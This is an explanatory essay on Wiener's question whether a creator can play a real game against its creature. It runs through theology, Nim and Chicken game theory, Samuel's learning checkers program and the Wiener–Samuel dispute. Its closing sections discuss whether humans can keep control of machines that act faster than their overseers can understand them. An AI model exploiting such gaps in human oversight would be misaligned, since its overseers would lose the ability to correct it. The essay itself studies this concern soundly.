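# Wiener's puzzle: can a creator play a significant game against its own creature?

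## The question, and whether God can play such a game

Wiener's puzzle is whether a creator can play a real game, one the creator might lose, against its own creature. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), first about God and then about "any creator, even a limited one". He found the divine case in the Book of Job and in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God and the Devil contend over human souls. His human example was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned to beat him.

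Wiener (1894–1964) founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. *God and Golem* grew out of lectures he gave at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris, though he completely rewrote the material for print. (A golem is a clay figure that comes to life in Jewish legend.) The book has three themes. The puzzle belongs to the first, machines that learn. The second is machines that reproduce themselves, and the third is men and machines working together, where Wiener turns to ethics and old tales of magic.

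Wiener argues that knowledge, power and worship are facts that people can study without first accepting a creed. Where a situation in a religious book closely resembles one in engineering, he thinks the engineering may help explain the religious situation. He admits that forcing religious material into this frame does violence to it, and he defends this by comparing himself to an anatomist, who also learns by cutting. He declines from the start to deal in absolutes such as omniscience and omnipotence, and his conclusion about God depends on that choice.

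### Games with a complete theory

Wiener never defines a "significant game", but his remarks on games just before and after the question make the meaning fairly clear. First, the game must have a clear test of success. The croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland* has none because the Queen of Hearts keeps changing the rules, so nobody can meaningfully win. Second, the result must be open when play begins, so that either side could lose. This rules out games with a complete theory, meaning a known policy that secures the best possible result from every position. Wiener's examples are ticktacktoe and Nim.

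The theory of Nim comes from Bouton (1901), in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*. Two players face three piles of counters. Each in turn picks one pile and takes as many counters from it as he likes, at least one, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To see who is winning, write the size of each pile in binary and add up the columns. If every column sum is even, the position is what Bouton calls a safe combination, and the player who has just left it on the table can force a win. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 the sum runs like this:

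| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Column sum | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The twos column is odd. (In modern terms, the "exclusive or" of the three numbers is 010, or 2.) The player to move can win if he can make every column even by reducing a single pile. For any two piles, only one size of the third makes every column even, so he has three possibilities to check. With piles of 4 and 5, the third must be 1. With 3 and 5 it must be 6, and with 3 and 4 it must be 7, but taking counters away can't turn the pile of 4 into 6 or the pile of 5 into 7. The only winning move is to take two from the pile of 3.

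After that, the opponent will lose whatever he does. He must change exactly one pile, which makes at least one column odd. In the leftmost column that he changes, a 1 has become a 0, and exactly one of the other two piles still has a 1 there. The winner reduces that pile to make every column even again. For example, if the piles are 1, 4 and 5 and the opponent takes one counter from the largest, he leaves 1, 4 and 4. The winner removes the single counter, leaving two equal piles, and then matches each of the opponent's moves in the other pile until no counters are left.

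If both players know this, the starting position decides who wins. There are 680 ways to lay out three non-empty piles of fewer than sixteen counters each, and only 35 of them are safe. The first player wins from the other 645.

Wiener says a game in this state has lost all interest, even as an amusement. He credits the mathematician John von Neumann with the idea that any game could in theory reach this state. Chess and checkers were still real contests in 1964 because nobody had worked out their complete theory. An omniscient player would already have that theory, so chess would be as uninteresting to him as Nim is to anyone who has read Bouton's theory of it.

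Wiener overlooks the fact that a complete theory tells a player the best result he can get, which is sometimes a loss. If an omniscient player must move from piles of 1, 4 and 5 against someone who has learned Bouton's rule, he loses. To escape, he would need some power outside the game, such as the power to slip an extra counter onto a pile. Omniscience would let him know the result in advance, but he would need something more like omnipotence to rule out losing. Wiener tends to conflate omniscience with omnipotence when he turns to God.

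### The argument about God and the Devil

His theological argument goes roughly as follows.

1. The Devil is one of God's creatures. This is orthodox Jewish and Christian doctrine, and to deny it is to accept a second, independent power of evil, as the Zoroastrians and Manicheans did.
2. In Job and *Paradise Lost* the Devil plays a game with God, for the soul of Job in the one and the souls of mankind in the other.
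3. Only a fool would play against an omnipotent and omniscient opponent, and the Devil is supposed to be a master of subtlety.
4. A God who has to put down a rebellion with thunderbolts does not have omnipotence. He has very great strength, and against mere strength the rebels might have won.
5. So either the contest is empty, or it is real and God is "something less than absolutely omnipotent".

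Wiener takes the second option, that God is in a real conflict and may lose it. Yet God made his opponent freely, and the opponent seems to have only the powers God gave him. Wiener therefore asks, "Can God play a significant game with his own creature?" He then asks the same question about any creator, even a limited one, before turning directly to the inventors of game-playing machines.

A believer could accept the dilemma and conclude that the Devil's war is futile and the Devil a fool, as plenty of Christians have. Wiener takes the other side because he thinks omnipotence and omniscience are not true superlatives but loose, reverent ways of asserting very great power and knowledge. Taken literally, they lead to paradoxes, such as the scoffer's question whether God can make a stone too heavy for him to lift. Wiener traces these paradoxes to the notion of infinity. Infinity divided by infinity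 has no definite value. When two quantities both grow without limit, their ratio may settle at 1, shrink to 0 or grow without limit too, depending on how fast each one grows. Setting "unlimited power" against "unlimited weight" seems to him indeterminate in the same way.

The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't fully support Wiener's reading of "omnipotent" as "very strong". Mathematicians dealt with infinity over infinity by saying more exactly what they meant, not by deciding that "infinite" means "very large". Theologians can do the same. They usually say that an omnipotent being can do anything logically possible, which excludes the unliftable stone without putting any ordinary limit on God. Wiener can adopt his reading as a choice of method, but using it as a premise comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a God who is merely very strong can obviously lose.

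### What Job and Milton describe

The two books fit the argument less well than Wiener suggests. In Job, God draws attention to his upright servant, and the adversary replies that Job is upright only because God rewards him for it. (The Hebrew has "the satan", the accuser, a member of the heavenly court; readers later identified him with the Devil.) God then lets the adversary destroy Job's property and children but not touch Job himself. Later he lets the adversary attack Job's body but not kill him. The adversary keeps to the limits God sets, and the two never test their strength against each other. They disagree about what a third party, Job, will do, and Job settles the matter by what he says.

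A contest of that kind can be real however powerful God is, provided God lets Job decide how to answer. The result is open for the adversary, who evidently does not know what Job will answer, and for Job, who does not even know there is a trial. It is harder to say whether the contest can be real for an omniscient God, who would already know the result.

Milton anticipated most of this. In Book III of *Paradise Lost*, God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and adds that his foreknowledge had no influence on the fault. The war in Heaven, in Book VI, is an uneven match. God limits the might of both armies, and the Son holds back half his strength when he drives the rebels out, because he means to expel them, not destroy them. Wiener's fourth premise, that God won by superior firepower, appears in the poem as Satan's explanation of his own defeat. Lying in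 Hell in Book I, he says that nobody had known how strong the thunder was. Milton gives the reader good reason to distrust him. The open choices in the poem belong to creatures, first the angels and then Adam and Eve, and Satan's one success comes through those choices.

### What it would mean for God to lose

The most direct reply to Wiener came from the philosopher Frederick Struckmeyer, whose *God and Gamesmanship* (1971) takes the analogy further than Wiener did. Just as God made man in his own image and gave him intelligence, man has made machines and given them the ability to solve problems. God's gift led to the Fall, which he did not intend but may have foreseen, and man's gift might lead to something comparable.

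Struckmeyer takes a significant game to be one with an objective criterion of merit, some way of computing real gains and losses. Nim would qualify by that standard, which cannot be what Wiener had in mind. Wiener also doesn't address what God would lose if he can lose. Struckmeyer concedes that this is hard to specify, but suggests that it would include the frustration of some of God's wishes, such as the wish that all men repent. He cites the Catholic writer Friedrich von Hügel, who said that anyone who accepts the doctrine of Hell already grants that God's will does not wholly triumph among human souls. On this account, people who hold this very orthodox belief are committed to a God who sometimes loses, without having to suppose that Satan rules Heaven.

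It also suggests how an all-powerful player could lose at all. A chess master who could easily overturn the board still loses if he abides by the rules and his opponent mates him. A God who gives creatures a free choice, and then lets it stand, has bound himself in much the same way. Struckmeyer notes that the God of the Bible keeps the freedom to change his mind and begin again, as in the Flood, but holds that this freedom does not extend to destroying persons. (Presumably he means souls, since the Flood drowned nearly everybody.)

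The philosopher J. L. Mackie had already raised a problem with such self-binding in his 1955 paper "Evil and Omnipotence", where he asked whether an omnipotent being can make rules that then bind him, or things that he cannot afterwards control. If he can lift the restraint whenever he likes, it is hard to call him bound, but if he cannot, there is now something he is unable to do. Mackie's solution was to distinguish the power to act from the power to decide what powers things shall have. A God who once held the second power without limit could use it to make independent creatures, and by that choice he would give up unlimited power to act. This gives Wiener nearly everything he asked for, a real contest with a God who is no longer absolutely omnipotent, without treating omnipotence as a figure of speech.

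Limiting God's power does not limit his knowledge, but some Christians, the open theists, believe his knowledge is limited too. Gideon Lee (2013) sets out their reasoning in *Googol-part Fugue* in order to oppose it. They argue that God cannot do the logically impossible, so once he has given people free will, he cannot also stop them from choosing badly. He gave it because he wants people to love him by choice. But if he knows the future, then the future is already determined, free will is an illusion, and God is responsible for evil. Since God is good, free will must be real, so he does not know the future. If this is right, God did not know how Job would answer, and the outcome of the game was as uncertain for him as for the adversary.

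The argument depends on the step from knowing the future to determining it, which Milton's God expressly denies, as does Lee. Lee imagines a perfected humanity that always chooses rationally and for the best, so that its choices are free yet entirely predictable. This may show that foreknowledge and freedom are compatible, but it does not restore a significant game, because two players who always make the best move, and know that they will, are in the same position as perfect players of Nim.

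Struckmeyer's notes point to a middle position, from Donald MacKay's *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe*. Even if someone knows what you will do, you would not be obliged to accept any prediction he told you, because hearing it might change your mind. Your future is therefore still open from your point of view, so a creature may be playing a significant game while its all-knowing creator is not.

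### When foreknowledge is a handicap

The political scientist Steven Brams showed that knowing the other side's moves can sometimes hurt, contrary to what everyone so far has assumed. In *Superior Beings* (1983, second edition 2007), which has Wiener's question among its epigraphs, he uses game theory to ask how a being with supernatural powers would fare against an ordinary one. This is a way of giving words like "omniscience" a definite meaning and seeing what follows. Brams insists that it is not science, because nobody could test it.

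His main example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or drive on. *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games* (Brams and Kilgour, 2017) gives the standard ranking of the four outcomes, from 4 for a player's best to 1 for the worst. The table lists the human's rank first and God's second.

| | God swerves | God drives on |
|---|---|---|
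| **Human swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Human drives on** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose God foresees the human's choice and makes the best reply to it. If the human is going to swerve, God drives on and gets 4 instead of 3. If the human is going to drive on, God swerves, because 2 is better than 1. A human who knows that God predicts perfectly can work out that swerving will bring him 2 and driving on will bring him 4. He therefore drives on and gets his best outcome, while God swerves and gets his second-worst. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. It depends on the human knowing about God's foreknowledge, so a God who kept it secret would avoid the paradox.

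The prediction need not be perfect. Brams and Kilgour analyse a predictor who is right with probability *p*, and their method also applies to Chicken. If the ranks are treated as utilities, the human's expected utility is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from driving on and 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from swerving. Driving on is better when *p* exceeds one half. But these utilities make a crash only slightly worse than backing down, and for someone who values his life it is far worse. If the crash has a utility of −100 and the others stay the same, driving on is better only when *p* exceeds 103/105, about 98 per cent.

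Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, a chapter of *Superior Beings*, finds the paradox in six of the 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes strictly. In most games of this size, foreknowledge therefore does not do this kind of harm, and Brams and Kilgour identify eight in which a good enough predictor brings about an outcome that is at least second-best for both sides. Brams also thinks that the superior being can escape the paradox if the rules are changed to let the players move and countermove in turn from an initial outcome. Jeff Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, disagrees, arguing that for games in their normal form the paradox has no resolution, and that omniscience is not the only divine attribute that can put its owner at a disadvantage.

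The same thing happens in games without a collision. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online forum thread, takes an example from the decision theory literature. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives his own number in dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. A human who knows that his opponent can simulate him perfectly writes 9. The opponent foresees this and can do no better than write 1. One participant explains that being predictable works here like a binding commitment, because it visibly removes an option the human would otherwise have had. Another grants that God loses at Chicken and concludes that God would decline to play or would change the game.

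That reply raises the problem of power again, because an omnipotent driver could stop the other car. Brams rules out such moves by assumption. *Playing with God*, a review in the magazine *Open* of his work on games with God, quotes him as saying that the superior being's powers "are not absolute". He makes the same concession as Wiener in order to have a game to analyse.

Brams's result mainly undermines Wiener's third premise. Playing against an omniscient opponent who keeps to the rules need not be foolish, and in a few games his omniscience helps the other player. But this doesn't make the game significant. In Chicken against an opponent known to be a perfect predictor, the result is as settled as it is in Nim, except that God loses, since he knows before he starts that he will swerve.

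Unlike God, a human inventor has no complete theory of checkers and cannot override what happens on the board. Wiener calls the builder of a game-playing machine a "limited creator", and a series of games can show whether such a creator can lose to his own creature.

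## The checkers program that beat its maker

Arthur Samuel got his first checkers program running at IBM in 1952. In 1955 he finished a version that could learn, and he showed it on television in February 1956. Wiener relied on the account that Samuel published in 1959. Samuel chose checkers over chess because the simpler rules let him concentrate on getting the program to learn. Each side has twelve men, which move diagonally forward and capture by jumping over an enemy piece. A man that reaches the far edge becomes a king and may also move backward. Captures are compulsory, and a player who cannot move loses.

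Samuel estimated that exploring every line of play would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. A machine that considered three every billionth of a second would need 10²¹ centuries. Nobody knew a method that guaranteed even a draw, so the program had to look a few moves ahead and judge the result, roughly as people do.

### How the program chose a move

The program generated every legal move, then every legal reply, and so on, usually to a depth of three moves. It went further if a capture was pending or an exchange was on offer, because counting pieces in the middle of an exchange is misleading. It never looked more than 20 moves ahead, and it usually took about half a minute to choose a move.

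It then rated each position it had reached with a scoring formula, a weighted sum of features. The main feature was piece advantage, with kings and men valued in a ratio of three to two. Others included mobility, control of the centre and threats to attack two pieces at once. Each feature compared the two sides, so a positive value meant one side was ahead in that respect.

The program chose its moves by the minimax procedure, which assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the program has two moves. After the first, the opponent can choose between replies that lead to scores of 8 and −2, and after the second, between replies that lead to 3 and 1. The opponent will choose the lower score each time, so the program values the first move at −2 and the second at 1, and plays the second. With a deeper search it works backward in the same way, taking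 the highest score wherever it is to move and the lowest wherever the opponent is.

### How it learned

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In rote learning, the program saved the positions it met in play, with the scores it had computed for them by looking ahead. If a later three-move search ended at a saved position, the saved score already took account of another three moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. It could then save the new score too, and use it to look even further ahead in later searches.

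Samuel also had to give the program what he called a sense of direction. Two kings nearly always beat one, so a program that has stored all those positions finds a winning position whichever move it considers, and may move among them for ever without finishing the game. He made it reduce a score slightly for each move of distance, so that it preferred quick wins and slow losses. To save space, it deleted positions that it seldom used. With about 53,000 positions stored, it played the opening very well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice, and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

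In learning by generalization, the program improved its scoring formula instead of saving positions. Samuel listed 38 features besides piece advantage, with 16 in use at any time and 22 in reserve. The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its formula during play, while Beta kept the same formula for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's formula, so Alpha next had to beat its own improved play. When Beta won, Alpha got a black mark. After three black marks, the program usually cut the weight of Alpha's leading feature to zero to force Alpha out of what was presumably a dead end.

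Samuel needed a way to measure the quality of Alpha's formula during a game, but the only measure available was the formula itself. He therefore had Alpha record the score of a position, then at its next turn calculate another by looking ahead from the new position. Looking ahead makes the quality of the formula matter less, so Samuel treated any difference between the two scores as a sign of error in the earlier one. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had been too low, so the features that had counted in Alpha's favour needed more weight and those that had counted against it needed less. If the later score was lower, the opposite applied.

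Alpha kept a running correlation between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of the error, and set the weights from these correlations on a very steep scale. After 42 games of one test series, a feature with a correlation of 0.45 had about a thousand times the weight of one with a correlation of 0.19. When a feature repeatedly had the lowest correlation, Alpha moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with the feature at the top.

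In the first test series, Alpha started with 16 arbitrarily chosen, equally weighted features and played 28 games against Beta. It won 16 and lost 12 but did not improve steadily, winning three of the first seven games, six of the next seven, then five, then two. Fairly good amateurs who played the program during the third group of games called it "tricky but beatable". By the end, it seemed to be approaching the standard of a better-than-average player.

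Samuel traced the erratic learning to several faults. An opponent's bad play misled the program about its own formula. The program also brought in new features too often, and it credited the position just before a spectacular capture rather than the quieter moves that had prepared it. He corrected these faults as best he could, and also required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the first 28 games of the new series, Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

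Samuel warns against comparing the two series strictly, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from copying Alpha during some of the second. The totals are also a poor guide to strength, since Alpha usually played an earlier version of itself and should win less often as it gets close to its best play. Better evidence of learning came after 13 or 14 games of the second series, when the program, without help from Samuel, corrected many features that had started with the wrong sign. Until then it had been counting advantages as drawbacks.

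### How new weights change the move

Wiener describes a simplified machine of this kind. It rates each legal move for command of the board, mobility and number of pieces, and plays the move with the highest total. He remarks that the weights of the three might have been 10:3:2 instead of 9:4:4, but does not work out what difference this would make. Here are two moves with invented values:

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Total with 10:3:2 | Total with 9:4:4 |
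|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 31 |
| Move B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 30 | 34 |

With the first set of weights the machine plays A, and with the second it plays B. Move A scores one point higher than B on command, one point lower on mobility and two points lower on pieces. The machine therefore plays A only if the weight of command exceeds the weight of mobility plus twice the weight of pieces.

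The learning procedure adjusts three numbers based on past games, which changes the machine's choice here and in many other positions that nobody has examined. Nobody has to tell the machine that B is better, or even to have thought of B. An opponent's trick that worked last week may now fail. The programmer wrote the procedure, but he would have to do the machine's arithmetic himself to know what move it will produce.

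### What Samuel kept fixed

In Wiener's example all three weights can change, including the weight of pieces, but Samuel's program calculated piece advantage separately, and learning could not alter it. He regarded it as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the program's task. Winning could not define the task on its own, because it happens at most once in a game and is usually far beyond the depth of the search. If Samuel had reversed the sign of piece advantage, the program would have played give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose, and learning would have improved its play at that game.

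Samuel gives another reason in a footnote. Alpha adjusts its formula so that the score of a position agrees with the score it works out later. It could make the two agree perfectly by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. It would then never find an error in its formula, but it would also have no basis for preferring one move to another. Piece advantage prevents this because it changes during play and is related to winning.

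Samuel also chose the list of features. He wanted the program to generate its own, but he knew of no satisfactory way to do this, and he could not define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use. He consistently refused, though, to supply standard openings or other human knowledge of how to play, so the program had to learn how much each feature mattered.

### What the win over Samuel amounted to

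Samuel claims in the abstract of his 1959 paper that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, and can do so in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. He gives no score for games between himself and the program. Wiener puts the time at 10 to 20 hours in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) and at "a day or so" in *God and Golem*. Samuel's figure is first-hand, and Wiener's are reasonably close to it.

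Wiener concedes that Samuel was no expert, and that after a little more instruction and practice he could beat the program again. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), still describes the programmer as "not a very good checker player". But the puzzle is only whether a creator can lose to his own creature, and he need not be a good player for that. Samuel's recovery even helps Wiener's case, because if the program had gone on to win every game, the result would have been as predictable as if it had never won.

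It is less clear how much of the victory was due to learning. The program needed 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 features, so in half a minute it could score at most 4,000, far more than Samuel could. It would have had this advantage even if its weights had never changed. Wiener argues that if Samuel had foreseen all the program's habits, he should have beaten it easily. That does not quite follow, because a person can know a rule and still be unable to apply it to thousands of positions in half a minute.

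The program's endgame was also weak. After 28 games, the version that learned by generalization still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, where the lone king can move back and forth between two squares. Wiener blamed the use of the same strategy throughout the game. Direct attack matters most on a crowded board, but once few pieces remain, the main problem is getting into position. He suggested that the machine work out a separate policy for the end of the game. Samuel later did something similar by giving the program different weights for three phases of the game, and then for six. By 1964 Wiener thought a little more study of the endgame might bring the machine close to master level, which proved much too optimistic.

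### The record against stronger players

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM called him a former state champion and one of the nation's foremost players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer disputes this in his book *One Jump Ahead*, excerpted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, and his tournament results never justified calling him a master.

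Schaeffer analyzed the game using Chinook, a much stronger program that he and his colleagues had written. The game was a draw until Nealey's 16th move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and let Samuel's program have a king for nothing. On move 25 the program weakened its own back row, which should have let Nealey escape with a draw. Samuel praised this blunder in his notes as a master stroke. Nealey missed his chance and conceded two moves later. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending, and that no human being had given him such competition in the endgame since 1954.

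Nealey won the rematch, six games played by mail over more than five months, with one win and five draws. The program then played Walter Hellman, the world champion, and Derek Oldbury, his challenger, and lost four games to each. The University of Alberta page dates these games to 1966, but Schaeffer and Lake (1996) date them to 1965, as does Samuel for the Hellman games. Samuel adds that the program drew one hurried over-the-board game with Hellman.

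By then Samuel had rebuilt much of the program. It searched more efficiently, and it learned from about 250,000 positions in recorded games, mostly between masters, by comparing the move it preferred with the recorded move. In 1967 Samuel reported that it still could not outplay masters. Ten years later the American Checker Federation's bulletin carried the assessment that several thousand "just average Class B players" could easily beat either Samuel's program or a rival one from Duke University. Truscott (1985), who co-wrote the Duke program, quotes the bulletin in an online discussion.

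Much of the public had the opposite impression. In 1992 Schaeffer asked an official of a Canadian funding agency why the agency had refused him a grant for checkers research. The official began by asking whether Samuel had already solved the game thirty years earlier.

### Chinook and the proof

Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began Chinook in 1989. Its first opponent for the world title was Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. He beat Chinook in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. The University of Alberta's *1994 Man vs. Machine World Championship* records that he withdrew from the rematch because of illness after six draws, and the title passed to Chinook. Chinook did not learn in the way Samuel's program did. Its makers tried setting the weights in its scoring formula automatically, but got better results by hand.

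Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. Working backward from finished games, they computed the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, 39 trillion in all. They also searched forward from the opening until the lines of play they needed reached these known positions. Compulsory capture helped because it clears the board quickly.

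They could leave out most of the game because proving that a player can draw requires only one adequate answer to each move the opponent might make. They found such answers for both sides, and had to examine only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

Schaeffer and colleagues call this a weak solution. It includes a strategy that never loses from the normal starting position, but it does not necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders. A strong solution would give the result from every position that can arise, as Bouton's rule does for Nim. Checkers still lacks a complete theory in this strictest sense.

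Even so, nobody can play a significant game against a program that uses the proof. From the normal starting position, its opponents, including the people who made it, can at best draw. Their position is nearly the reverse of the one Wiener imagined for God, because here the creature has the theory.

The proof makes much less difference to a game between two people. Anyone can learn Bouton's rule in a few minutes, but the checkers databases fill 237 gigabytes, and nobody can memorise them. Tournament organisers also choose the first three moves at random, because experts find the usual start boring, and the proof did not require solving most of these openings. Wiener expected a solved game to lose all interest. Ernest Hall, a robotics researcher quoted in Live Science's *Computer Program Can't Lose at Checkers*, expected people to keep playing, as they had with chess after a computer beat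 the world champion.

Checkers was already a draw under perfect play in 1959, although nobody could prove it, and Samuel still lost to his program. Neither of them knew how to play perfectly, so each could beat the other. Whether a game is significant therefore depends on what its players know and can work out, as well as on its rules.

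## Whether losing to a machine means losing control of it

Wiener thought Samuel's losses to his own program showed that it had partly escaped his control, but Samuel disagreed. The two argued about it in *Science* in 1960, and Wiener returned to the subject in *God and Golem*, where his argument is simpler but weaker.

### What Samuel did not foresee

In the book, Wiener is answering people who say that the designer built in all of the machine's unexpected intelligence. He agrees that this is true in one sense, but denies that the designer must have foreseen every habit the machine acquires. His argument is:

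1. If Samuel had foreseen all the program's new habits, he would have had no difficulty in beating it.
2. For a considerable period he did not beat it, and it beat him fairly consistently.
3. So he had not foreseen all its new habits.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the first premise is doubtful, because a player can lose merely by being slow. The maker of a calculator may know exactly what it does at each step and still lose to it at multiplying ten-digit numbers. Samuel explained his own defeats in much the same way. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports Samuel's view that the program used no information or technique beyond human reach, and that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it finish an unimaginative analysis in a few seconds that would take a person years.

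Wiener could reply that foreseeing a habit means more than knowing the rule behind it. If Samuel had known every reply the program would make, he could have steered it into a losing mistake. (This would not work against a program that never makes one, such as one that plays from the proof that checkers is a draw.) But then his loss shows only that he did not know every reply in advance, just as the maker of a calculator does not know every product it will compute. So the argument has either a doubtful premise or a conclusion nobody would deny.

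Wiener has a better point about learning. If a program always makes the same move in the same position, anyone who has beaten it once can beat it again by repeating the same moves, however fast the program is. Once the program starts to learn, they may have to find a new way to win.

Samuel's 1959 paper also contains better evidence of surprise than his losses to the program. In the first series of tests, at least 20 different features held the largest weight at one time or another. Two of them lost the top place and later regained it with the opposite sign, so a feature that had counted most in favor of a position came to count most against it, or the reverse. Samuel says he discovered some of the features more or less by accident, including one that measured how the pieces were spread about a diagonal of the board and had no connection with the usual checkers lore.

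Samuel did not foresee all the program's faults either. In the early experiments, the program chose a move using one set of weights, changed the weights, and then compared its next score with the one it had computed before the change. The weights swung back and forth. Samuel compared this to the instability that long feedback delays cause in electrical circuits. He fixed it by having the program recompute the earlier score with the new weights. Wiener's essay in *Science* is also mainly about information that arrives too late.

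### Understanding that comes too late

In the essay, which he first gave as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, Wiener rejects the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He also rejects the conclusion people often draw from it, that a machine must remain under human control because people can interfere at any time and change its policy. He thinks this attitude had led people to dismiss the dangers of machines and to contradict the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who predicted that machines might take control of mankind.

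Wiener himself argues that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He grants that we may sooner or later be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But this could take years or even generations, and the machine may finish its task long before then. People could still criticise what it had done, but too late to prevent any harm. Wiener therefore wants our understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance. He gives the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

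A person can prevent harm only if he can notice the problem, understand it and act before the machine causes the harm. A faster machine leaves him less time to do this, even if it is no cleverer than he is.

Samuel's checkers program shows how much longer a person can take to check a machine's moves than the machine took to choose them. The program could compute 4,000 scores for a single move, and a person who spent ten seconds checking each one would need 11 hours. The games in the first test series averaged 34 moves a side, so checking one side's moves in a game could take nearly 380 hours, while the program needed 17 minutes to choose them. This delay hardly matters in checkers, because the game can do no harm while the person checks the moves.

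Understanding may fall behind for reasons other than speed. Wiener describes levels of policy, which he compares to Bertrand Russell's hierarchy of classes, classes of classes and so on. The lowest level is playing with fixed weights, and the next is learning from past games. Above that is deciding how much of the record still matters, since old games lose value as the theory of the game develops. A designer working at a higher level writes a method for finding a policy without having to know which policy it will find. According to Wiener, the designer then lacks an effective understanding of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. He saw no definite limit to the levels machines might reach, though he expected the brain to remain better at some level for a long time.

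Being able to stop a machine may not be enough to control it. Wiener compares the machine's operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not learn until too late that he should have used it.

The same difficulty arises when the person is the faster of the two. Wiener's example is a scientist taking part in the development of science, a process so slow that 50 years are like a day in one man's life. The scientist sees only a small part of this process and can only partly judge whether his work will serve the ends he cares about.

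Wiener's comparison with slavery is less convincing, because a slave has wishes of his own and Wiener gives no reason to think that a checkers program has any. A master wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener thinks clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman owners. Such an owner would have kept his legal power but lost his influence by relying on the slave's judgement. Something similar could happen with a machine. In the U.S. News & World Report interview *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener describes the danger of machines getting the upper hand as essentially "intellectual laziness".

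### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply, which had "A Refutation" in its title, appeared in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* gives the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or subsidiary intentions derived from them by rules the programmer also specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe in magic, or believe that human will is an illusion and that people are as mechanical as machines. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* has a version in which Samuel names Wiener as holding the opposite view.

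The two men were closer on the question of will than this suggests. Wiener's 1960 essay does not say that machines have wills. In 1952 he had expressly denied that their dangers were those of an independent will, and called them "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". His argument about speed does not require a machine to have a will, since the driver hits the wall even though the car has none.

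The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is true only in the sense that every move follows from the program and its data, as Wiener more or less conceded in 1964. The machine can still produce things its programmer did not know. Samuel had started many features with the wrong sign, and the program corrected the signs. The program also learned from its opponents' play, so Samuel did not put in everything himself. Wiener says that such a machine takes part of its playing personality from its opponents.

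Samuel could call the corrected weights subsidiary intentions, because they served the aim he had given the program. This is a reasonable account of where they came from, but it leaves open whether he would have recognised them and how long he would have needed to find out what they did.

Samuel held to his position. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he calls AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and predicts that it will reduce technological unemployment. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), a draft for a talk, he quotes another passage from the 1962 article, in which he calls it a paradox that man must be smarter than a machine to make it appear smarter than man.

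At checkers, though, the program was for a time better than Samuel, so he must mean that a programmer needs a superior understanding of how to make a machine learn. Even that understanding was less than one might expect, since Samuel admitted that apparently nobody knew enough about checkers to define a set of features that did not overlap. He gave the program a redundant list and left it to sort out the features.

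In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praises Wiener's 1952 paper as level-headed but says that Wiener later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. In Samuel's view, Wiener died too soon, in 1964, to see that his fears were "largely unjustified" and that the computer would contribute greatly to human progress.

Yet Samuel also says that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain severely limited. By 1981 they had become much faster, more complex and more reliable than Wiener had foreseen, so one of his reasons for calm had disappeared. The lack of disasters after 1964 does count against the urgency of Wiener's warnings, but it hardly tested his argument, because there were so few learning machines. In the 1983 draft, Samuel quotes a handbook of AI as saying that "in general, learning is not noticeable in AI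 systems". He complains that the same handbook devotes an embarrassing amount of space to work from twenty years earlier, mainly his own.

### Being outplayed, surprised and unable to intervene

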